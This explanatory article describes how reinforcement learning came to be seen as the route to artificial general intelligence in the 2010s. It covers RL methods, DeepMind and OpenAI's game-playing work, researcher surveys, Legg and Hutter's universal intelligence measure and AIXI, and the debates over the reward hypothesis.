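# Reinforcement learning as the expected route to artificial general intelligence in the 2010s

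## Reinforcement learning, general intelligence and the laboratories of the 2010s

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by letting it act and strengthening the behaviour that earns reward. During the 2010s many researchers expected it to be the main route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that matches or exceeds people across a very wide range of tasks. DeepMind, a London company that Google later bought, and OpenAI, its younger rival in San Francisco, did the most to act on that expectation. Both became famous for programs that beat expert human players at difficult games. But from about 2020 the most general AI systems were language models, which learn by predicting text, and RL returned mainly as a way to improve those models after that initial training.

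The term "RL" refers to both a kind of problem and the methods for solving it, and arguments about whether RL leads to AGI can shift between the two meanings unnoticed.

### Agent, environment and reward

In an RL problem, an agent acts in an environment, which is a real or simulated world. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the environment's state, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. *Part 1*, the opening chapter of OpenAI's primer for newcomers, defines the return as the reward added up over time, and the agent's goal as maximizing the return. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each observation.

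Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a very small example with five squares in a column. The agent starts on one of the middle three squares and can move up or down. Reaching either end square finishes the episode, but only the bottom square gives a reward, which is 1. The agent observes which square it is on, and the best policy is always to move down.

Most RL methods count a reward for less the later it arrives. They multiply it by a discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the discounted return is

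r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

OpenAI gives two reasons for discounting future rewards: money now is better than money later, and without a discount the sum of rewards over an endless future may not converge to a finite number. In the corridor, with γ at 0, only the final step onto the bottom square has any value, so the agent has no guidance further back. With γ at 1, an agent on the middle square has no reason to prefer down to up, since it can go up, turn round and still collect the full reward. With γ at 0.9, the shorter route is worth more. Murphy points out that the designer has to choose the discount as well as the reward.

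A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows a particular policy from then on. In the corridor, with γ at 0.9 and the best policy, the square next to the goal has a value of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The value of a state equals the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Many methods use the action value, or Q-value, which is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards.

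### Learning by trial and error

Anyone with a map of the corridor can compute those values by hand. RL methods are for agents that have no map and must learn by acting.

Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step. Take a game with more reward to collect than the corridor offers. The agent's current estimate for some action is 2. It takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state where the best available action has an estimated value of 5. With a discount of 0.9, the evidence from this one step suggests that the action was worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Researchers call this figure the target. The old estimate was 3.5 too low, but a single step might be a fluke, so the agent closes only part of the gap. A learning rate of 0.1 closes a tenth of it:

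2 + 0.1 × (5.5 − 2) = 2.35

In symbols, with η for the learning rate, s and a for the state and action, and s′ and a′ for the next ones:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The 5 in the example is an estimate and may be a bad one, so Q-learning corrects guesses using other guesses. This works well in the corridor. Murphy starts every estimate at zero and sets the learning rate to 1. In the first episode the agent wanders until it steps onto the bottom square, and only the estimate for that last move changes, rising to 1. In the second episode the estimate for the move before it rises to 0.9, and in the third the estimate for the move before that rises to 0.81. The effect of the reward spreads back one square per episode.

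The reward can affect the estimates only once the agent has found it. Commonly, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and occasionally tries a random one, in case it is better. When the estimates are stored in a table, as here, Q-learning provably reaches the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state for ever and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. Laboratories have limited time, however, and in a long game with sparse reward (reward so rare that random behaviour almost never finds it) the estimates may stay at zero.

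Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes the idea as making actions that lead to higher return more probable and actions that lead to lower return less probable. In the corridor, the agent might begin by moving up or down with equal probability. Some runs end at the bottom and earn 1, while others end at the top and earn nothing. After each batch of runs, the training step raises the probability of the moves that did better than average. Over time the policy becomes less random, as intended, but it can also settle too early on mediocre behaviour.

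*Part 2* of OpenAI's primer, written in September 2018, compares the two approaches. Policy-gradient methods tend to be stable because they directly optimize what the designer cares about. Q-learning fails in more ways, but when it works, it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill (better sample efficiency) because it can reuse old experience. Policy-gradient methods usually have to discard experience once the policy has changed.

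Q-learning and policy gradients are model-free methods, meaning the agent never learns to predict what its environment will do next. A model-based agent has such a predictor, either supplied or learned, and can use it to try out moves in advance. The rules of chess are a perfect model of chess, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, used them to plan ahead. Outside board games, a perfect model is rarely available. An agent that learns its own model will get parts of it wrong, and OpenAI warns that training then tends to exploit the errors, producing an agent that performs very well in the learned model but badly in the real environment. In 2018, model-free methods were more popular and better tested, but they needed a lot of experience to learn. This is a serious problem for a robot that wears out, but it hardly matters for a simulated game that a computer can replay millions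 of times.

### What a neural network adds

A table with one entry per situation works for an environment as small as a corridor. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) gives the number of possible positions in the board game Go as 10¹⁷⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No table will hold that many entries, and no agent will visit more than a tiny fraction of the positions.

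A neural network replaces the table with a function. It takes in an observation, such as the pixels of a screen, passes it through layers of arithmetic that depend on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and outputs either a value for each action or a probability of taking it. Training changes the parameters slightly at each step. Because the same parameters are used for every observation, a change made after one position also shifts the estimates for similar positions, including ones the agent has never encountered. RL that uses a neural network in this way is called deep RL, and nearly all the famous RL results of the 2010s used it.

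The guarantee for Q-learning no longer holds when an approximate function replaces the table. Murphy describes how learning can become unstable when a method combines three things: an approximate function, targets built from the method's own estimates, and experience gathered under a different policy from the one it is learning about. One well-known example has seven states and no rewards, so the correct value of every state is zero. The estimates still grow without bound, even with an approximator much simpler than a neural network. Deep Q-learning combines all three things, so making it work took some engineering.

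### Where the signal and the data come from

RL competed for attention with two other ways of training a network. In supervised learning, people label each example with the right answer, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, so the amount of data is limited by how much they have time to label. In self-supervised learning, the training signal comes from the data itself. The training program hides part of a text or an image, and the network's prediction is compared with the hidden part. Nobody has to label anything, so the data can be as large as the supply of raw text or images. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) adds that supervised training usually aims at one task fixed in advance, while self-supervised training yields general-purpose representations that help with many.

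An RL agent gets less guidance from its training signal than a network learning to predict text, which is corrected at every word. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of chess, where the only real reward comes at the end of the game, perhaps 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. That reward does not identify the move that decided the game. Working out which actions deserve the credit or the blame is called the credit assignment problem.

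The data also differ. Supervised and self-supervised systems learn from data collected beforehand, while an RL agent generates its own experience through its actions. A weak player therefore mostly sees the positions that weak play leads to. But a large part of RL's attraction was that an improving player keeps producing harder material for itself, and no human expert has to know the right answer first.

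*Dive into Deep Learning* also stresses how general the RL framework is. One can recast a labelling task as RL by treating each possible label as an action and rewarding the learner according to how good its choice was. This shows that RL can describe a great many problems, but not that RL methods are a good way to solve them. The recast task is harder than the original because the learner receives a score for its choice instead of the correct label.

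Working systems often combined reinforcement learning with other methods. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict plausible moves from human experts' games, then improved through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself.

### Language models and pretraining

A language model is a network that predicts text, usually by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens so far. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict a very large body of data. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways of adapting the pretrained model to a particular use. Developers can fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the task, or they can prompt it by describing the task in words, which leaves its parameters unchanged.

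Prompting is the less obvious of the two. To find out whether a restaurant review is favourable, someone can give the model the review followed by "I'm" and look at what it predicts next. If the likely continuation is "happy" or "glad", the review is positive. The model was not trained to classify reviews, but it learned how because the skill helped it predict text. The same method works for a great many other tasks.

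Researchers had experimented with pretraining since the early days of deep learning, so it was available throughout the years when RL drew the most excitement. Unlike self-play, pretraining relies on data from people, who wrote nearly all of the text.

### What counts as general intelligence

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 as a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. Legg later co-founded DeepMind.

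The usual definition of artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches or exceeds people across a very wide range of tasks, has known weaknesses. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) classes it under "performance superiority" and objects that it does not specify which people or which tasks, so anyone claiming success can pick a convenient comparison. The best defence is that if a system does expert work across most paid occupations, demanding further evidence of generality looks like quibbling. The objection still applies to the 2010s, when laboratories often measured generality by the number of games one method could learn, a measure limited by the range of games chosen.

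Later definitions of AGI try to address gaps in earlier ones. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, from 2023, treats capability and generality as separate scales, so a program that beats everyone at Go but can do nothing else rates very high on capability and very low on generality. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult and tests ten areas of cognition taken from human psychometrics, including reasoning and memory. On that scale, the language model GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with strong results on knowledge and very poor ones on long-term memory storage. Researchers in the 2010s had no agreed scale of this kind, and some of their disagreements about how near AGI was arose because they defined it differently.

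### Chronology

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind.
- **2013:** DeepMind publishes its first results on Atari video games.
- **2014:** Google buys DeepMind.
- **December 2015:** OpenAI's founders, among them Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announce the laboratory.
- **2016:** AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul.
- **2017 to 2019:** OpenAI publishes its results on the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind its results on StarCraft II.
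- **2020:** OpenAI introduces the language model GPT-3.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

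## What the belief claimed and how widely it was held

"The RL-first view" is a convenient label for the belief that progress to AGI would run mainly through reinforcement learning. Three claims make it up:

- The definition claim: to be intelligent is to be good at gaining reward in many environments.
- The sufficiency claim: reward-driven learning, with enough computing power and rich enough environments, would produce AGI without relying on human data.
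- The order claim: the practical path is to build agents first, beginning with games, and to widen their environments step by step.

Some people held all three, but none of the claims follows from the others.

### Holding one claim without the others

The definition claim gives a test for intelligence but no method for building a system that passes it. Legg helped turn the claim into a formula called universal intelligence, but someone who accepted the formula could still expect a hand-written program, or a network that learned from text, to score highest. Conversely, someone might think that intelligence is a matter of understanding and that reward is a poor way to define it, yet expect enough reward-driven training to produce understanding as a by-product.

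The definition claim differs from the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta researcher and co-author of the classic RL textbook. Sutton's hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what conditions goals must meet for this to hold, without affirming or refuting it. Because the hypothesis is about what an agent wants, one could accept it and still doubt that pursuing reward explains how an agent comes to see, plan or speak.

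In 2021 Sutton, David Silver of DeepMind and two colleagues went further, with a hypothesis they called "reward is enough". According to *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply by critics, the four proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximization of reward, and argued for reward maximization as a pathway to AGI. This combines the definition claim with something close to the sufficiency claim, though it appeared only after the decade had ended. The critics answer that natural intelligence has to balance conflicting objectives, an ability that may not arise from maximizing one number. They add that even if a single reward were sufficient for AGI, building it that way would be a mistake, because it makes a harmful outcome much more likely. *Reward is not enough* (2022) accepts that RL has shown its power "in a limited class of applications" but rejects reward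 maximization as a framework for studying intelligence at all.

Sutton is also the best example of someone who wanted to start with agents but not with games. Sutton's slides from about 2015, *Creating Human-level AI*, borrow a definition of intelligence from the AI pioneer John McCarthy (the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world) and present RL as a very general statement of the AI problem. The plan begins with robots, which would generate large amounts of data and set themselves small problems. They would learn to predict and control their own sensor and motor signals, then build planning and curiosity on top of that. If it worked, Sutton wrote, "we may have all the general principles we need". Games appear in the slides as history. Sutton gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance that it never comes.

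A researcher could also accept the order claim but doubt the sufficiency claim. Games are easy to run and come with a score, so a laboratory might start with them for convenience and plan to add human data once its agents had to deal with people.

### Two weaker views

Many statements that sound like the RL-first view are much weaker claims. One common position is that AGI will need RL along with several other things. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the slides for a lecture at Imperial College London, Arulkumaran wrote deep learning plus RL as a subset of AGI in set notation, followed by a question mark. As a forecast, this position is very hard to refute, because any successful system that uses some RL will fit it.

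Another position is that large neural networks will suffice, regardless of how they are trained. In February 2016 Elon Musk wrote to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, that linking a large number of deep networks "sounds like the right approach or at least a key part". He did not mention reward in that passage. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange during its legal dispute with Musk.

Deep RL results encouraged both people who believed in RL and people who believed in neural networks. When a network learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, the first group could credit the reward signal and the second could credit the network. Researchers could not tell from a high score which explanation was right. They would have had to train similar networks on different signals and see which became more general.

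### AlphaGo, and language models tuned with RL

AlphaGo, the obvious example to cite for the RL-first view, supports the weaker view that RL is a valuable ingredient, since self-play improved a network that imitation had already made competent. Its training began with human games, so it cannot confirm a claim about learning without human data. DeepMind's later Go programs, which dropped the human games, are a fairer test of that claim. AlphaGo also searched through possible moves as it played, and Sutton, in slides that predate its famous victories, credited earlier progress in computer Go to similar large-scale search. AlphaGo gives some support to the order claim as well, at least to the choice of games as a place to start.

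A language model pretrained on text and then tuned with RL is harder to classify. Without RL, the model can still do many tasks when prompted. But if developers skip pretraining and reward an untrained network for correct answers to questions in English, it produces random tokens and almost never earns a reward, which is an extreme case of the sparse-reward problem.

The tuned model therefore counts against the sufficiency claim as worded, however much the RL stage adds. It also counts against the order claim, because its developers built a broad predictor of text first and then turned it into an agent. The model is consistent with the definition claim, since it might collect plenty of reward in many environments. A defender of RL who replies that the last stage contributes the most important abilities may be right, but that is a claim about how much each stage contributes, which is weaker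 than the RL-first view of the 2010s.

### Legg's forecasts

Shane Legg was predicting when AGI would arrive before DeepMind existed. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, 2028 as the mean of his probability distribution, and 2018 to 2036 as the range with a 90% chance of containing it. TIME reports that in a 2011 interview he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028.

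In 2009, Legg thought that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle, given the trend of the previous decades. He thought the brain looked like a sensible AGI design with a reinforcement learning system underneath, and neuroscientists had told him that they already had a good idea how that system worked. The "really tough nut" was the cortex, but he guessed that within ten years researchers would have generative models good enough to fill its role. A generative model learns to reproduce the patterns in its data, which is closer to what a language model does in pretraining than to Q-learning. RL was essential to Legg's picture of AGI, but he thought researchers had nearly worked it out.

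Legg made a similar case in a talk in London that October. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, lists the talk's three assumptions about the early 2020s: very fast desktop computers, powerful algorithms for deep belief networks (an early type of deep neural network), and a fair understanding of reinforcement learning in the brain. Legg was also already using games to measure progress. The talk described a general learning algorithm that could play noughts and crosses and a simple Pac-Man, and in 2011 Legg suggested that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them.

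These forecasts come from one person, and their dates are a poor guide to how much they depended on RL. Long after the expected route to AGI had shifted largely to language models, The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported almost the same forecast, for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do.

### What the surveys asked

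*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the survey that came closest to measuring this belief. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded, and they could choose any number of the 17 options. Cognitive science was the most common choice (47.9%), followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience (42.0% each) and artificial neural networks (39.6%). Almost a third chose the option for methods not yet known.

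Müller and Bostrom's list of 14 named approaches included swarm intelligence but not reinforcement learning. Supporters of RL could have ticked neural networks, neuroscience, or "other methods" already known to at least one investigator (23.7%), so the results don't show how many there were. Müller and Bostrom described the options as an eclectic mix of no great significance, included partly to make people think before naming a date. Still, the omission suggests that RL was not yet a prominent candidate in 2012.

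The sample is slanted toward people who attended specialist conferences. Two conferences on AGI supplied 72 responses and a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI supplied 43, while only 29 came from the hundred most-cited AI authors. All respondents had received the questions by May 2013, before DeepMind's first Atari paper, so the survey records opinion from before the excitement about deep RL. A smaller poll of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference had a similar result. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that a strong majority expected designs combining several approaches to contribute more than any narrow technique.

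For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran a better-timed survey in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. They asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, including several games, but not which approach would lead to AGI. Each milestone went to a few dozen randomly chosen respondents.

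| Milestone | Respondents | Median forecast, years from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 24 | 6 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 46 | 7.2 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 38 | 8.8 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 42 | 9.6 |
| Match a human novice at a random computer game after ten minutes' play | 44 | 12.4 |
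| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 42 | 17.6 |

The respondents' forecasts did not fit the order claim, which implied that machines would master games first and language much later. They expected machines to answer factual questions before fully mastering Atari, and to write school essays less than a year after it. They also distinguished between winning and learning efficiently. The survey estimated that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his lifetime. Respondents thought that matching the best players on a human amount of practice would take until the 2030s. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, about four decades later than the forecast for StarCraft.

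These answers don't show which route to AGI respondents expected, because respondents may have imagined a separate specialized program for each milestone. The answers do make it unlikely that the typical machine learning researcher in 2016 saw superhuman game-playing as the last step before AGI. If anything, respondents underestimated how well deep RL would do at games. DeepMind's Agent57 reached the Atari milestone in March 2020, about five years before the median date in the table. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which combines the 2016 answers by another method, puts the even-odds date as late as 2033.

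### Counting papers

Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, measured which topics researchers wrote about rather than their opinions. For *MIT Technology Review*, Hao downloaded the abstract of every paper in the "artificial intelligence" section of arXiv, a large open archive of scientific papers, up to November 18, 2018, and tracked the words in them. Hao found three main shifts: towards machine learning around 2000, towards neural networks from the early 2010s, and towards reinforcement learning in the last few years of the data.

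Hao traces the rise of RL to AlphaGo's defeat of the world champion in October 2015. The date is slightly off, since AlphaGo played the European champion, Fan Hui, that month and Lee Sedol the following March. But the effect on researchers is easy to believe, because Sutton had extrapolated the trend in computer Go in his slides and projected that a program could be world champion in 2025.

Hao warns that the archive's AI section begins only in 1993 and holds a fraction of each year's work. A more serious limit is that the number of abstracts mentioning RL doesn't measure support for the RL-first view, because an author may use RL to route network traffic or steer a robot arm without any thought of AGI. Hao also notes that supervised learning was still the most commonly used kind of machine learning and had by far the most practical applications. More recent counts have the same problem.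 Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* that RL and robotics was the largest and fastest-growing field at a leading conference, at a time when the most general systems were pretrained language models.

### Mixed views inside OpenAI

Even at a laboratory famous for RL, opinion was mixed. In his reply to Musk's February 2016 email, Sutskever disagreed that one breakthrough would be enough. He listed three other problems researchers would have to solve: unsupervised learning (learning from data without labels), transfer learning, and lifetime learning, in which a system keeps learning for as long as it runs. He added that the field was "doing pretty badly with language right now", and that people could not yet build AI because they lacked key ideas.

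RL is missing from the list. Sutskever may have thought it already worked well enough to build on, or he may not have considered it central. Either way, the list fits badly with the sufficiency claim, since someone who believed that reward and computing power would be enough would not put learning from unlabelled data at the top of the unsolved problems. Views also changed quickly. Sixteen months later, Sutskever sent Musk an update with a section headed "Self play as a key path to AGI".

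### Was it "many researchers"?

Hao's count shows that interest in RL surged late in the decade. It is a fair guess that many of the people involved expected RL to be some part of AGI, but no survey tested this.

It is too strong to say that many researchers held the sufficiency claim. Nobody polled them on it, and the most closely related surveys do not suggest that many did. The evidence consists of statements by a few prominent people, and some of these, including Legg's, are more hedged than their reputation suggests. Sutton made the strongest claim. *We are all going south*, an attendee's notes on one of his talks, records his view that RL can explain all of intelligence, in contrast to Yann LeCun of Facebook, who gave it only a small place. The definition claim had mostly the same few known supporters, and it was easier to accept because it did not commit anyone to a method.

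The best evidence for the order claim, by contrast, is what laboratories built and funded. A few dozen people who chose the projects at DeepMind and OpenAI could base the field's most visible AGI efforts on it, regardless of what other machine learning researchers thought.

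## The arguments from theory and from animal brains

Three years before DeepMind was founded, Legg and Hutter (2007) gave a mathematical form to the definition claim, that to be intelligent is to be good at gaining reward in many environments. In *Universal Intelligence*, they collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula that gives any agent a score. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist at the Australian National University, had already described the agent that would score highest.

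### A score for any agent

A tester needs a way to tell an agent its goal. Explaining the goal in words works only if the agent understands language, and building it in restricts each agent to one task. Legg and Hutter used reward, as animal trainers do. Their formula therefore uses RL's framework of an agent, an environment and a reward, but none of RL's learning methods, so it applies even to a person pressing buttons.

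The environments are all those that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance, provided the total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones. They measure the complexity of an environment μ by K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ, its score is

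Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 5 bits. A specialist gets full reward in the simplest environment and none in the other two, while a generalist gets 0.7 in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.7 |
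| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Score** | | **0.5** | **0.547** |

The generalist scores slightly higher. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions earned reward after which observations. Their measure gives chess little weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments.

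Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The informal definition doesn't require it either, since "a wide range" doesn't imply favouring simple worlds.

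The formula also does not measure AGI in the sense of matching people at a wide range of tasks. Legg and Hutter admitted they did not know how well a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms.

### AIXI, the highest possible scorer

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world, with simpler ones more probable. As observations and rewards arrive, it gives more weight to the environments that fit them. Before each action, it considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all the environments that remain possible. No agent can score higher than AIXI, because the score is defined as the same sum that AIXI maximizes.

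No computer can run AIXI. Finding K for an environment means finding the shortest program that describes it, which requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. Jan Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no algorithm, however long it runs, can produce a series of guesses that always settles on exact AIXI's choices. Such an algorithm does exist for an agent that comes within a small margin of the best, but nobody can say how long it would need to settle.

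AIXI gave supporters of RL a theoretical example of a completely general reward-maximizer, but it is weak evidence for the methods laboratories actually used. It extends Solomonoff induction, an ideal theory of prediction, to an agent that acts, and most of its power comes from predicting its environment as well as possible given what it has observed. One could therefore read AIXI as an argument for building a very good predictor first.

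Legg and Hutter's survey of other intelligence tests includes Matthew Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing test with a test of how well a program compresses text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. They accepted that a program that compressed dialogue extremely well could pass a Turing test, but they also recorded the criticism that a powerful compressor might not be easy to turn into a general-purpose AI.

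### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theoretical work fixes the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealized computer that runs the programs. Suppose the second environment in the table takes 3 bits on a different machine instead of 2. Its weight falls from 1/4 to 1/8, and the generalist's score falls to 0.7 × (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.459. The specialist still scores 0.5 and now ranks first, although neither agent has changed.

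A standard theorem limits how much program lengths can change between machines. A translator from one machine's language to the other's has a fixed length, so switching machines never adds more than that many bits. This limit is good enough for many purposes, but it doesn't prevent the ranking from changing, and in the example one extra bit reversed it. Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

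Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly the choice of machine can affect AIXI. They constructed a machine that gives a very short program to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on this machine considers departing too risky unless it expects almost no reward from the policy, so it may never learn that the penalty isn't real. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted binary digit, it could settle for getting a third of them right, when random guessing would get half. The rigged machine need not differ much from an ordinary one. If AIXI's threshold for departing is a thousandth of the maximum reward, ten extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the rigged one.

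With a suitable choice of machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They called the machines they had used unnatural, but nobody had found a principled way to decide which machines are natural.

This removes the hope of a neutral scale of intelligence, though it leaves the informal definition intact. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg, who was by then at DeepMind, and Veness set out to build a practical test based on the formula. Any such test has to fix a reference machine, and that choice partly determines which agents score highest. A laboratory makes a similar but less formal choice when it selects a collection of video games to measure generality.

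### Whether one number can express every goal

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known argument that pursuing reward will produce intelligence, a claim that does not follow from defining intelligence in terms of reward. The argument has three premises: rewards can express the goals that intelligence serves, earning as much reward as possible in a rich environment requires all the abilities associated with intelligence, and an agent can learn to do this by trial and error.

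Sutton's reward hypothesis is the strongest version of the premise about goals, since it covers every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* explains that if intelligence is the computational part of achieving goals, as McCarthy held, and achieving any goal amounts to maximizing a reward, then solving RL is enough to build AI.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues found goals that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward, the usual kind, depends on the agent's current situation and action, but not on what it did earlier. For example, a designer might want an agent on a grid to always move in the same direction, no matter which. No Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all the others.

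A smaller example of theirs, restated with rooms and buttons, shows the source of the problem. An agent moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and the designer wants it to press a different colour in each. If the two acceptable policies (red then green, green then red) each earn 10 per round trip, the four buttons' rewards add up to 20. The two unacceptable policies (red in both, green in both) use the same four buttons, so they also earn 20 between them, and at least one of them must earn 10 or more.

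Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random tasks in small environments for each setting they tried, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no reward that expressed them. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is awkward for a designer who wants one general agent and can't list its environments in advance. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*, so the examination of the idea was partly internal.

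*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* later gave the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a goal. The goal, described as a set of preferences between possible histories, has to satisfy five axioms. Four are the classic axioms of rational choice under uncertainty:

- **Completeness:** any two prospects are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
- **Transitivity:** preferences do not go round in circles.
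- **Independence:** mixing the same third prospect into both options does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** for any prospect ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

The fifth concerns time and requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiply the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The value of a history then follows the standard RL equation, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The theorem also has a computer-checked version.

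The button task violates the fifth axiom because the better colour in one room depends on what happened in the other. Giving the agent a memory and including it in the state fixes this. The same fix works for some attitudes to risk. For example, a gambler who cares most about a predictable total wins 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to take another 0 or 1. The right choice is the opposite of the first result, so the gambler has to remember that result.

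Goals with firm limits are harder to accommodate. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximize fares while keeping its average energy use under a cap. It prefers a modest plan that meets the cap to a lucrative one that slightly exceeds it. Now suppose that, whichever plan it chooses, a coin toss decides whether it follows that plan or makes the same very economical trip instead. Both averages now fall under the cap, so the company prefers the lucrative plan, which violates independence. A supporter of the reward hypothesis can call such preferences irrational, but people and regulators often set such limits. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) continues this work with multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

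*Scalar reward is not enough* objects to using a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but some compromises can't be selected by any weighting. Suppose one plan scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two plans gets at least 5 and the third gets 4, so the agent never picks the balanced plan. The paper proposes giving the agent a separate reward for each objective, and argues that animals work this way: evolution selects for reproduction, but the animal itself has hunger, thirst, pain and social drives, which operate on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days.

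These objections weaken Sutton's hypothesis more than they weaken *Reward is enough*. Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from Sutton's, and they don't need every goal to be expressible as a reward, only one reward whose pursuit requires intelligence. An agent with several rewards would still be a reward-maximizer, so the critics are proposing to change RL, not replace it. The objections are a bigger problem for anyone who wants the resulting AGI to pursue a particular goal faithfully.

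### From reward to abilities

*Reward is enough* argues, mainly through examples, that the abilities associated with intelligence can arise from maximizing reward. A squirrel trying to minimize hunger has to recognize good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead rivals, so perception, planning, memory and social skill all serve one goal. The choice of goal may hardly matter, since an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery or set up a company.

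Silver and colleagues hypothesise that language and the other abilities will appear without anyone rewarding them directly. They cite AlphaZero, which developed openings, tactics and endgame skill from a reward for winning alone. They intend their hypothesis as more than the trivial point that some reward can be found for any behaviour, as when a designer gets grammar by rewarding an agent for each grammatical sentence.

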